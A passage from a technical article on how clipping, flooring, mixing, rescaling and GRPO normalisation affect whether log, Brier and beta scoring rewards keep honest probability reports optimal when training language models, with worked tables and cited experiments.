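The derivative of H(p)/p is ln(1 − p)/p², which is always negative, so there is a single cut-off. A forecaster does best on average by reporting 0 when p is below the cut-off and by reporting p itself when p is between the cut-off and one half. For small p, H(p)/p is about ln(1/p) + 1, so the cut-off is about e times ε, or 2.7ε. The next table gives exact cut-offs. Its last column gives the largest average gain from reporting 0 instead of p, which occurs at p = ε and equals −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

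| Reward limit −M | Equivalent ε | Largest p best reported as 0 | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.001 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.31 | 0.126 |
| −1.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.216 |

With a limit of −3, a forecaster who believes an event has a 13% chance maximizes their expected score by reporting 13%, but at 12% they should report 0%. The same cut-offs apply to the distance from 100%, so a forecaster who believes 88% should report 100%.

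At ε = 0.001, this is mostly a theoretical problem for yes-or-no questions. It affects only probabilities below 0.27%, and the gain from dishonesty never exceeds 0.001, while an ordinary disagreement between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 produces log advantages of about 0.08. The problem is more serious with a limit of −3 or −2, which someone might well choose to keep rare penalties from dominating training. At −2, the honest report is best only for probabilities between 31% and 69%.

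Even then, a model may not end up at the dishonest optimum. In the table for p = 10%, the floored score peaks at the honest report, dips at 5%, and is highest at 0. A model that varies its forecasts only slightly around 10% would stay near 10%. But if it sometimes reports 0, those samples earn more on average than the honest ones, so training makes them more common.

The floor can remove more total probability from the best forecast when a question has several possible answers, because the small probabilities add up. Suppose one answer has a 98% chance and ten others have 0.2% each. With ε = 0.001, the honest forecast averages −0.144, and a forecast of 100% for the likeliest answer averages −0.138. The best forecast therefore omits a total chance of 2%, though it would still include a single event with a 2% chance on a yes-or-no question. Ye and colleagues train on prediction-market questions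 with two or more outcomes, so this effect could have occurred in their runs with the floored log score, though its size would depend on how many very unlikely answers the questions had.

The cut-off also has a geometric explanation. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against p, is the curve −H(p). Under a proper score, the expected score for any fixed report is a line tangent to this curve, which never rises above it. With the floor at −M, the expected score for a report of 0 is a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to −M at p = 1. The curve starts at the same point but drops vertically at first, so the line, whose slope is finite, is above it for small p. The cut-off is where the two cross. If M is less than 2 ln 2, the line is still above the curve at p = 0.5, where the curve reaches its minimum of −ln 2.

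### Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1

A limit above −2 ln 2, about −1.39, therefore drives every report to 0 or 1. This rules out combining the log score with a well-known practice in reinforcement learning, clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. DeepMind's early Atari-playing agents did this so that they could use the same learning rate for every game, even though the games' point scales differ hugely.

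The upper limit has no effect on the log score, which is never positive, and the lower limit sets a floor of −1 (M = 1). A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain averages 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × (−1), or −0.55, if she reports 70%, and −0.30 if she reports 100%. For a coin flip, reporting 0% or 100% averages −0.50, while honestly reporting 50% averages −0.69.

Once every report is 0 or 1, the forecaster receives 0 for a correct forecast and −1 for a wrong one. This is the usual accuracy reward minus one, and her reports no longer show how confident she is. Keeping only the sign of each reward has the same result, because every forecast short of complete certainty then receives −1 whatever the outcome.

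The program can make the scores run from −1 to 1 without changing the best report if it clips the report at 0.001 and then rescales the resulting scores linearly.

### Mixing the report

A mixed report can never reach 0 or 1, which makes mixing a tempting way to avoid infinities. The program takes the log score of m = ε + (1 − 2ε)q, and the expected score is highest when m = p. Solving for q gives

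q = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The best report differs from p by ε(1 − 2p)/(1 − 2ε), always away from 50%. With ε = 0.05, it is 72.2% for a probability of 70% and 16.7% for a probability of 20%. For any p at or below ε, it is 0. The mixed score is therefore improper and distorts reports at every probability except 0, 50% and 100%. When ε is 0.001, the distortion is at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

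The distortion from mixing is smooth and reversible, unlike the jump to 0 under a floor. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, a user who knows ε can recover p by computing m. Equivalently, the program can treat m as the official forecast instead of the number the model wrote.

Mixing is also the right choice when the labels are wrong at a known rate. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, an ordinary proper score rewards a report of η + (1 − 2η)p. With ε = η, the mixed report equals that value exactly when q = p, so mixing at ε = 0.01 restores the incentive to report the true probability when 1% of labels are wrong. This works only if the error rate is known and is the same for both outcomes, and an automatic grader is unlikely to meet both conditions.

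### Tied samples and lost signal

Clipping can also prevent a model from learning which of its errors was worse. If the probabilities for all the samples in a group fall beyond the same limit and the samples are wrong, they receive the same score, so each has an advantage of zero.

Suppose four samples predict a probability of 0.96 and four predict 0.999, with ε = 0.05. The next table gives the advantage of the 0.999 samples. The last column is the average advantage if the event has a true probability of 0.5.

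| Operation | Event happens | Event fails | Average at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.020 | −1.84 | −0.91 |
| Report clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score floored | +0.020 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Report mixed | +0.019 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

The pure log score strongly favours the less overconfident forecast. If the report is clipped, both forecasts count as 0.95 and score the same on every outcome. Under the floor, they tie only when the event doesn't happen. When it does happen, 0.999 still scores higher, so training pushes a badly overconfident model towards even more confidence. The push is weak, but nothing in this group opposes it, and its direction is the same for every p above 0.

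One moderate sample restores the signal. If seven forecasts are 0.999 and one is 0.7, the moderate forecast has an average advantage of +0.63 on a coin flip even with the floor, because it scores −1.20 on failure while the others score −3. The signal disappears only when every sample in the group lies beyond the limit. At ε = 0.001, that requires all eight forecasts to be above 99.9%, or all eight to be below 0.1%.

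A classifier whose output comes directly from a sigmoid has the same problem with its gradient. If the output is 99.99% on a coin flip and ε = 0.001, the pure log score has an expected slope of −0.50 in the logit. Clipping the report makes the slope zero, because small changes in the output no longer affect the score. With a floored score, failures contribute nothing to the slope and successes push the output up slightly. Mixing leaves a slope of −0.045, about a tenth of the original and still in the right direction. The steep slope on confident errors is a main reason for using the log score in a classifier, so it is worth checking that a safeguard against infinities has not removed it.

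### The truncated log score of 1966

Psychologists encountered the infinite penalty long before anyone trained language models. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for ways to score students who give a probability for each possible answer to a test question, so that students maximise their expected score if and only if they state their probabilities honestly. Rippey (1986), in *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, credits them with a "truncated logarithmic scoring function".

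Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, describe a logarithmic score for computerised tests. For a question with k answers, a student who gave probability r to the right one receives 50 log₁₀(kr) points, so spreading probability evenly earns zero. They restrict responses to at least 0.01, accepting some loss of accuracy for very small probabilities, but add that the limit can be much lower where those probabilities matter.

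Restricting students' responses amounts to clipping the report, but the point values in the paper fit a floor on the score better. The maximum for three answers is about 24 points, which is the score for putting 100% on the right answer. A student who had to leave 1% on each of the other two could get only 23.4. The paper also discusses a student who sets one response to 1, which the restriction would forbid.

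If the program accepted such responses and capped the penalty, its score was slightly improper. On a question with two answers, a student would do best to write 0 for any answer they thought was less than about 2.7% likely. The gain would be at most 0.22 points on a scale spanning 100 points, so students were unlikely to notice.

### A clipped log reward in practice

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a clipped log reward to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO for two passes over the trivia questions in TriviaQA. The model answers and then states its confidence from 0 to 10. They treat the answer as fixed and train only the confidence, so the reward does not push the model to change its answer. To compute the reward, they divide the stated confidence by 10, clip the result to between 0.001 and 0.999, and rescale the log score to run from −1 to 1.

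If the rescaling is linear, a right answer at level 10 earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. At level 9, a right answer earns 0.97 and a wrong answer earns 0.33. The reward for a confident error at level 9 is therefore positive, but its sign doesn't matter because training compares rewards with a baseline.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues note that clipping leaves the model unable to distinguish confidences within 0.001 of either end, and argue that this is negligible for a small ε. With eleven levels this doesn't happen, because no level lies strictly between 0 and 0.001. But ε also determines how sure the model must be before level 10 has a higher expected reward than level 9, which they don't discuss.

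Moving from 9 to 10 gains ln(0.999/0.9), or 0.104, when the answer is right and loses ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.61, when it is wrong. Level 10 is therefore better only if

p > 4.61 / (4.61 + 0.104) = 0.978.

Level 9 is best from 85.5% to 97.8%, a wider range than the rounding interval of 85% to 95%. The threshold for level 10 would be 96.0% with ε = 0.01 and 99.1% with ε = 0.000001, and it approaches 100% as ε shrinks to zero. On a coarse scale, then, changing ε for numerical stability also changes when the model should use the top and bottom levels.

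This has a small effect on measured calibration. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 85.5% and 97.8%, answers at level 9 would be right 91.6% of the time, and a perfectly trained model would show a calibration gap of 1.6 percentage points at that level.

The clipped formula printed in the paper's appendix doesn't match its description in the text, because it clips the report only at the lower end. For a right answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the larger of q and ε, which is correct at that end. For a wrong answer, it takes the logarithm of the smaller of 1 − q and 1 − ε. At level 10, 1 − q is 0, so the formula still gives ln 0 and an infinite penalty.

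Training can't have used that formula literally. The untrained model was often wrong at high confidence, so it would have received an infinite penalty almost immediately, and no linear rescaling could have fitted that penalty into the range from −1 to 1. Clipping at both ends, as the text describes, keeps the rewards finite.

Another way to repair the formula is to use the larger of 1 − q and ε for wrong answers, which would make it a floored score. The choice hardly matters for this scale, since the threshold for level 10 would be 97.76% instead of 97.78%. It would matter for a model that could report any probability.

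The trained model became much better calibrated. The next table compares its TriviaQA results with those of some alternatives. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model's stated level | 0.346 | 0.586 |
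| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe trained on internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Level stated after log-score training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63%, as expected when training doesn't change the answers. The probe is a separate small network that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. The probe and the trained model have about the same calibration error, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the trained model ranks its answers better.

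Four other models improved too, though not always as far. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B. The probe had lower ECE than the trained model in all four cases, but the trained model had higher AUROC in every case except Gemma. The coarse levels can't explain the errors of 0.09 to 0.15 in the last three models, so a proper incentive evidently didn't make their reports fully honest.

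Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not vary ε or train a matching model on a bounded score, so their results can't show whether the log score caused the improvement or whether ε = 0.001 was a good choice. The results are still good evidence that a model can be trained successfully on a log reward with a clipped report.

Results on questions with several answers were weaker. On the QAMPARI set, where the untrained model got about a quarter of its answers right, training cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. Another comparison in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same set-up, which suggests some variation between runs or evaluations.

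The model trained on TriviaQA also kept some of its improvement on unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training lowered its ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised its AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293.

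## Which rescalings keep honest reporting optimal

Clipping and flooring change only extreme reports or scores, but training programs also rescale rewards across their whole range. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant keeps honest reporting optimal, but applying a nonlinear function to the scores usually doesn't. The original GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards isn't safe either, because it can turn any smooth proper score into something close to the linear reward from the rain example.

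### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a program replaces the score S(q, y), where y is the outcome, with

a·S(q, y) + b(y),

where a is a positive constant and b may depend on the outcome but not on the report. The expected reward is then a times the old expected score, plus p·b(1) + (1 − p)·b(0). The added part is the same for every report, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which report comes out on top. The honest report stays the best one, and every regret is a times what it was.

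The linear rescaling that Bani-Harouni and colleagues apply after clipping does not change which report is optimal. Ye and colleagues evaluate their models partly by subtracting the crowd's log score on an event from the model's. Using that difference as the reward would also leave the optimal report unchanged, because the model's report does not affect the crowd's score.

A multiplier that depends on the outcome does move the best report. Let a₁ multiply the score if the event happens and a₀ if it doesn't. The expected reward is

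p·a₁·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·a₀·S(q, 0),

which is proportional to the ordinary expected score of a forecaster who believes

p′ = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The best report is therefore p′. If a designer doubles the score whenever the event happens, to give rare disasters more weight, a model that believes the event has a 10% chance maximizes its expected score by reporting about 18%.

Adding a term h(q) that depends on the report also breaks properness. The slope of the expected reward becomes w(q)(p − q) + h′(q), which equals h′(p) at the honest report q = p. Honesty can be best for every p only if h′ is zero everywhere, so h must be constant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves this and treats the case of a bonus for reports above a threshold. Under the Brier score, a bonus of 0.01 for any report of at least 90% makes 90% the best report for anyone whose belief is between 80%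 and 90%. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) concludes that someone who screens on a scored report cannot also expect it to be truthful.

### Bending the scores along a curve

To avoid the log score's infinite penalty, a designer might pass the score, ln q, through a function with a finite range. Here q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The exponential gives e^(ln q) = q. This is the linear reward, whose best report is 0 or 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to between −1 and 1, and gives tanh(ln q) = (q² − 1)/(q² + 1). Here are the expected rewards for a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance.

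| Report q | Log score | tanh(log score) | tanh(log score / 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.600 | −0.138 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.490 | −0.121 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.368 | −0.144 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.300 | −0.300 |

With plain tanh, the best report is 100% for every belief above one half. Dividing the score by 5 first distorts reports much less, because tanh is nearly straight close to zero. The best report for a belief of 70% is then about 71%. The distortion is still large for rare events, whose scores are far enough from zero for tanh to flatten. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance maximizes the expected reward by reporting 0.34%.

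The direction of the distortion follows from the slope of the curve. If f is the curve, the slope of the expected reward at the honest report is

p(1 − p)·w(p)·[f′(S(p, 1)) − f′(S(p, 0))].

When a forecaster's probability p is above one half and the score treats the two outcomes alike, an honest report scores higher if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the rescaling f gets steeper as scores rise, as the exponential does and as tanh does for negative scores, the forecaster gains by reporting a probability higher than p. If f gets flatter, the forecaster gains by reporting a probability closer to 50%.

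Economists call the hedging case risk aversion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an investor pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²] for a report r, where x is 1 if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the project has a 75% chance of success expects 81.25 from reporting honestly, but gets only 43.75 if it fails. Reporting 50% pays 75 for certain, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it. A program that took the square root of this payment would create a milder incentive to hedge, with a best report of about 69% for the same 75% belief.

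Liu and Saona also cite a 2010 repair by Fang and colleagues, in which an investor who knows the analyst's utility function applies its inverse to a proper score before paying. Without that knowledge, the investor has few options. For the exponential utilities Liu and Saona study, the only rules that are proper at every level of risk aversion either ignore the report or, apart from some extra freedom for reports of certainty, are versions of the zero-one score, which pay one fixed amount if the outcome rated more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't.

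Some nonlinear rescalings keep honest reporting optimal. The bracket above is zero if f has the same slope at the honest forecaster's two possible scores. For the log score on a yes-or-no question, f(S) = −(1 − e^S)² has this property and produces the Brier score. This curve is convex for scores below ln ½ and concave above it. A designer who wants a bounded reward can use it, but an arbitrary squashing function generally won't have equal slopes at the two scores.

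### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides every score in a group by the same standard deviation. All forecasts in the group concern the same event and share its outcome, so the divisor is different if the event happens than if it doesn't. In effect, the score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the outcome, unlike in the harmless rescaling a·S + b, where a is constant.

In the earlier group of seven forecasts of 0.95 and one of 0.999, if the true probability is 95%, training on the plain log score makes the 0.999 forecast rarer. After the division, that forecast's advantage is +2.65 if the event happens and −2.65 if it doesn't, whichever score is used. Its average advantage is 2.65 × (0.95 − 0.05), or +2.38, so training strongly favours the overconfident forecast.

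Any group with only two distinct reports behaves like this, because the division removes the size of the gap between their rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the sign of the reward difference remains in a group of two samples. The higher forecast then wins whenever the event happens, so it wins on average whenever p exceeds one half.

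For larger groups, Ye and colleagues derive the shifted target. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the sampled reports' scores when outcome k occurs. In a large group, the program divides the update for outcome k by approximately σₖ. Outcome k occurs with probability pₖ, so its scores enter the average update with weight pₖ/σₖ instead of pₖ. Those weights don't add up to 1, but dividing by their sum only changes the size of the update. The update therefore points towards the best report for a forecaster who believes

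p′ₖ = (pₖ/σₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ/σⱼ).

This equals the honest probability only if the spread is the same under every outcome. (Programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and Ye and colleagues carry it through their proof.)

They also give an argument that doesn't need large groups. Multiplying every score by 10 when the event doesn't happen changes the best report, as shown above, but leaves every normalised advantage the same, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. The program therefore can't use normalised advantages to distinguish two reward functions that have different best reports.

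### Why a bounded score is no protection

With two outcomes and sampled reports close to a common value q, the spreads have a simple form. The expected score has slope w(q)(p − q) for every p. Setting p to 1 and then to 0 gives the slopes of the two payments: w(q)(1 − q) if the event happens and −w(q)q if it doesn't. If the reports have standard deviation s, the scores therefore have standard deviations of about

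σ₁ = w(q)(1 − q)s and σ₀ = w(q)q·s.

Their ratio is (1 − q):q. The weight function cancels, and it was the only thing that distinguished the log, Brier and spherical scores.

Putting these spreads into the formula for the target gives

p′ = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

or, in terms of odds, the honest odds multiplied by the reported odds. A model that honestly reports 70% has odds of 7 to 3 on both counts, so its target is 49 to 9, or 84%. Once it reports 84%, the target is about 93%. The target keeps moving away until the reports reach the end of the range. The next table checks the approximation with reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in equal numbers and a true probability of 0.7.

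| Score | Spread if event happens | Spread if it does not | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.118 | 0.284 | 85% |
| Brier | 0.049 | 0.114 | 84% |
| Spherical | 0.057 | 0.127 | 84% |

A report that lies d above the group's mean has a normalised advantage of about d/s if the event happens and −d/s if it doesn't, which averages to

(2p − 1)·d/s.

The linear reward would give the same advantages. Without the division, the average is w(q)(p − q)d, which changes sign at q = p, so the drift stops at the honest report. With the division, the average has the same sign at every q, so reports drift toward 1 if p is above one half and toward 0 if p is below. Here are the average advantages in a group containing exactly one report of each value, again with p = 0.7.

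| Report | Log, mean subtracted | Log, also divided | Brier, mean subtracted | Brier, also divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.53 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | +0.017 | +0.08 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.012 | +0.45 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

This flaw doesn't appear in mathematics problems with one right answer, because the reward for a given text is fixed. The divisor varies from question to question but doesn't depend on a chance outcome. Liu and colleagues, who recommended removing the division, said it causes a "difficulty bias" that gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. That bias changes which questions get the most training, but when the outcome depends on chance, the division can change which report is best for a single question.

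The approximation can fail if the samples range widely over the whole scale. The two spreads can then be nearly equal, in which case the update points close to the honest report. The drift becomes strong only as the model's reports become less varied. The target also depends on the model's current reports, so training does not maximise a fixed objective. A model that reports 30% when p is 70% has a target of 50%, which is lower than the honest probability but still raises its reports.

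The analysis also assumes large groups and a shared outcome. If each sample includes a confidence in its own answer, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the two-outcome formula doesn't apply as it stands. Ye and colleagues also hold the evidence fixed in their proof, but their actual samples involve separate searches and may draw on different articles.

With three or more outcomes, the division doesn't always exaggerate the forecast. Suppose the honest forecast is (50%, 30%, 20%), and half the samples report (45%, 34%, 21%) while the other half report (55%, 26%, 19%). Under the log score, the samples' scores vary least when the third outcome occurs, so dividing by the spread increases that outcome's weight the most. The target becomes (44%, 20%, 36%). Ye and colleagues show that the division never flattens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, but in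 general it can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or shift probability between outcomes without doing either.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) gave the first clear demonstration in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable parameters that chose one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score. They compared four training methods: GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, PPO, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which uses the mean reward of the other samples as the baseline and also omits the division.

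GRPO pushed the reports to 0.99 for categories with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for the rest. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less for the other three methods. A complete collapse to these extremes would produce almost exactly that error, because if the true rates above 0.5 average 0.75, a report of 0.99 is off by 0.24. Accuracy was 75% for all four methods because it depends only on whether each report is above or below 0.5.

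Bereket and Leskovec also ran ten updates on each batch of samples, with tight and loose limits on how far the policy could move, and the results hardly changed. In this setting, that rules out GRPO's policy clipping (which is separate from any clipping of rewards or reports) as the cause.

The second experiment used the language model Qwen3-4B and data from cell biology. The model had to state the probability, from 1 to 99 per cent, that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training.

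| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The groups had only four samples, so the problem isn't confined to the large groups in the theory. For the other methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward. To see where GRPO would converge, they took its checkpoint from the same late point in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall. Stopping early would have produced a better GRPO model than the table suggests.

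All of these runs used the log reward. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only calculated the advantages, found the same bias, and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper scores in general. The cancellation of w(q) supports the conjecture for closely spaced reports on yes-or-no questions.

Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on resolved prediction-market questions. They did four training runs, using the Brier reward and the floored log reward, each with and without the division. Within each pair, they kept everything else the same, including the group size of 16 samples. They tested the models on 3,188 forecasts from Forecast-Dojo, a set of market questions that the model revisits on several dates. The Brier score here is the negative sum of the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from −2 to 0.

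| Training reward | Divided? | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Floored log | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Floored log | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Removing the division improved both scores by similar amounts, whichever one was used as the reward. In the main evaluation on the same events, the untrained model had a Brier score of −0.731 and a uniform guess had −0.771. Training with the division therefore seems to have made the model worse than it was before training and, under the log reward, slightly worse than a uniform guess.

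Invalid forecasts account for part of the gap in the Brier pair, because they receive the worst possible score. Without them, the scores are about −0.714 with the division and −0.672 without it, a gap roughly half the size of the one in the table. They make almost no difference in the log pair. When Ye and colleagues compared each pair only on forecasts that were valid in both runs, the gains in both scores remained statistically significant.

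The share of questions on which the top-rated outcome was right didn't differ significantly, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.114. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into reliability, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and resolution, how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The division mainly worsened reliability. Models trained with it reported higher confidence and spread less probability over the alternatives. Each configuration was trained only once, so the significance tests cover variation between questions but not between runs. Still, forecasts worsened under both rewards, and in the way the theory predicts for yes-or-no questions, even though 190 of the 230 test events had more than two options.

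### The mean, the batch and the reference model

Subtracting the group mean keeps honest reporting optimal for an ordinary score because, once the outcome is fixed, the other samples' rewards don't depend on what this sample reports. The argument fails if they do. Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the mean removes more than half the intended weight of a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, and all of it in groups of two. If a designer adds such a bonus to a proper score, subtracting the mean is likely to interfere with the bonus, and the bonus itself also depends on the report.

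Another option is to discard groups whose rewards have no spread, as the GRPO variant DAPO does (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Every advantage in such a group is already zero, so discarding the group doesn't change the direction of any single question's update.

Dividing the scores for all questions by one constant is an instance of the safe form a·S + b, provided the constant doesn't depend on the outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which Liu and colleagues note is the more usual form of normalisation in reinforcement learning, comes close to meeting this condition. In a batch of 64 questions, one outcome has little effect on the divisor, but the effect isn't always negligible. A surprising outcome that brings a penalty of 6.9 under the log score inflates the divisor and so shrinks its own penalty, which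 slightly favours overconfidence. A constant fixed in advance, or computed from earlier batches, avoids this.

Dividing rewards by their batch standard deviation can make training less stable even if it doesn't change the target. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, found that when almost all rewards were alike, the small standard deviation inflated the updates, and removing the division made training more stable. Removing it made little difference when the rewards varied more.

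Many programs also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over texts. The score itself remains proper, but the best policy no longer always gives the honest report. It produces each text with probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × e^(expected reward / β).

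Suppose the reference model's reports on some type of question are normally distributed around 90%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the honest probability is 70%. Under the Brier score, the best policy's reports centre on about 71% when β = 0.001 and about 87% when β = 0.1.

Multiplying the score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the constant a matters once this penalty is present. The choice of score also matters. If p is 0.1% and β is 0.001, a report of 1% has a Brier regret of 0.00008, which lowers its probability relative to an honest report by about 8%. Its log regret is 0.0067, which lowers that relative probability by a factor of more than 800. Bereket and Leskovec used β = 0.001 in their gene experiment, and it didn't prevent GRPO's overconfidence. Ye and colleagues used no such penalty.

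## Bounded scores that stay strictly proper, and what they give up on rare events

A designer who wants rewards within a fixed range can use the weight function to build a bounded score, instead of clipping, flooring or bending the log score. For infinitely many bounded scores, the honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected reward. But no bounded score can match the log score's emphasis on very small probabilities all the way down to zero.

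### Building a score from its weight function

Choose any function w(c) that is positive for every c between 0 and 1. Define the payment as

S(q, 1) = −∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over c from q to 1, if the event happens, and

S(q, 0) = −∫ c w(c) dc, over c from 0 to q, if it doesn't.

As the report q rises, the first payment rises at the rate (1 − q)w(q) and the second falls at the rate q·w(q). The expected score therefore has the slope

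p(1 − q)w(q) − (1 − p)q·w(q) = w(q)(p − q).

As before, the score is strictly proper when its slope has this form and the weight is positive. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and the spherical weight gives the spherical score minus 1.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill gave a version of this result for smooth scores in 1966. Schervish extended it to essentially every proper score for two outcomes in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) presents a more accessible proof under some restrictive assumptions.

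The worst scores are S(0, 1) and S(1, 0). Their sizes add up to the integral of w over the whole range, because (1 − c) + c = 1. A scoring rule built this way is therefore bounded exactly when its total weight is finite. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, the size of each worst score is half the total weight. The Brier score has a total weight of 2 and a worst score of −1, while the log score's total weight is infinite. With a fixed limit on the penalty, putting more weight on extreme probabilities means putting less on the rest of the range.

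Clipping the report is equivalent to setting the weight function to zero below ε and above 1 − ε, so all reports within each range get the same score for a given outcome. Flooring the score stops the reward for one outcome from changing with the report while the reward for the other keeps changing, which no weight function can produce.

### The beta family

Buja and colleagues introduced a family of scores with the weight

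w(q) = q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1).

The log score has α = β = 0 and the Brier score has α = β = 1, up to a constant factor. The spherical score is outside the family. The next table shows each score scaled to have a weight of 4 at 50%, the same as the log score. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst possible scores.

| Score | Weight at 0.1% ÷ weight at 50% | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
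| Beta, α = β = −½ | 4,000 | unbounded |
| Log (α = β = 0) | 250 | unbounded |
| Beta, α = β = ½ | 16 | 3.14 |
| Brier (α = β = 1) | 1 | 2.00 |
| Spherical | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Beta, α = β = 2 | 0.004 | 1.33 |

The first row is the score implicit in boosting, a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. As α and β grow together, the weight concentrates around 50% and the score approaches the zero-one score.

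Beta scores are bounded if α and β are both positive. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the worst scores as −B(α, β + 1) if the event happens and −B(α + 1, β) if it doesn't, where B is the beta function. (Buja and colleagues state that the losses are "bounded below" if α and β exceed −1, but that condition concerns the best possible loss, not the worst.)

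A positive α limits the penalty for a low report when the event happens, and a positive β limits the penalty for a high report when it doesn't. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the first penalty has a limit. Tan and colleagues use this combination and call it the Brier-Log Hybrid. A model that states confidence c receives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so its penalty can grow without limit only when it is confident and wrong.

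Turtel and colleagues trained forecasters on Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) scores, each scaled to a total weight of 1. Under Beta(2,8), the worst score is −0.8 if the event happens and −0.2 if it doesn't. They describe this score as placing more weight on errors at low probabilities, but this holds only for moderately low ones. The weight peaks at about 3.5 at a probability of 12.5% and falls to 0.07 at 0.1%. The Brier score with the same total has a weight of 1 everywhere, about 14 times the Beta(2,8) weight at 0.1%. A bounded beta score that emphasises very rare events needs an α between 0 and 1.

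The direction of an asymmetric score is also easy to get backwards. Raghu and colleagues score language-model agents that state, at each step of a task, their probability of eventually succeeding. They include Beta(2,4) and suggest that choosing α below β emphasises overconfidence on failed tasks, but their formulas for the worst scores suggest the opposite. Under Beta(2,4), an agent loses at most 1/60 for being sure of success and failing, but up to 1/30 for being sure of failure and succeeding. On a failed task, raising the stated probability from 75% to 95% adds less than 4% of the maximum penalty for failure, compared with 34% under the Brier score. A score that puts more weight on low probabilities penalises high overestimates only lightly, and Tan and colleagues deliberately use such weights for the rewards at the overconfident end of their range.

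### Capping the weight of the log score

A designer can also keep the log score's weight over most of the range and limit it only near the ends. Let w(q) be 1/(q(1 − q)) between ε and 1 − ε, and hold it at its value at ε,

W = 1/(ε(1 − ε)),

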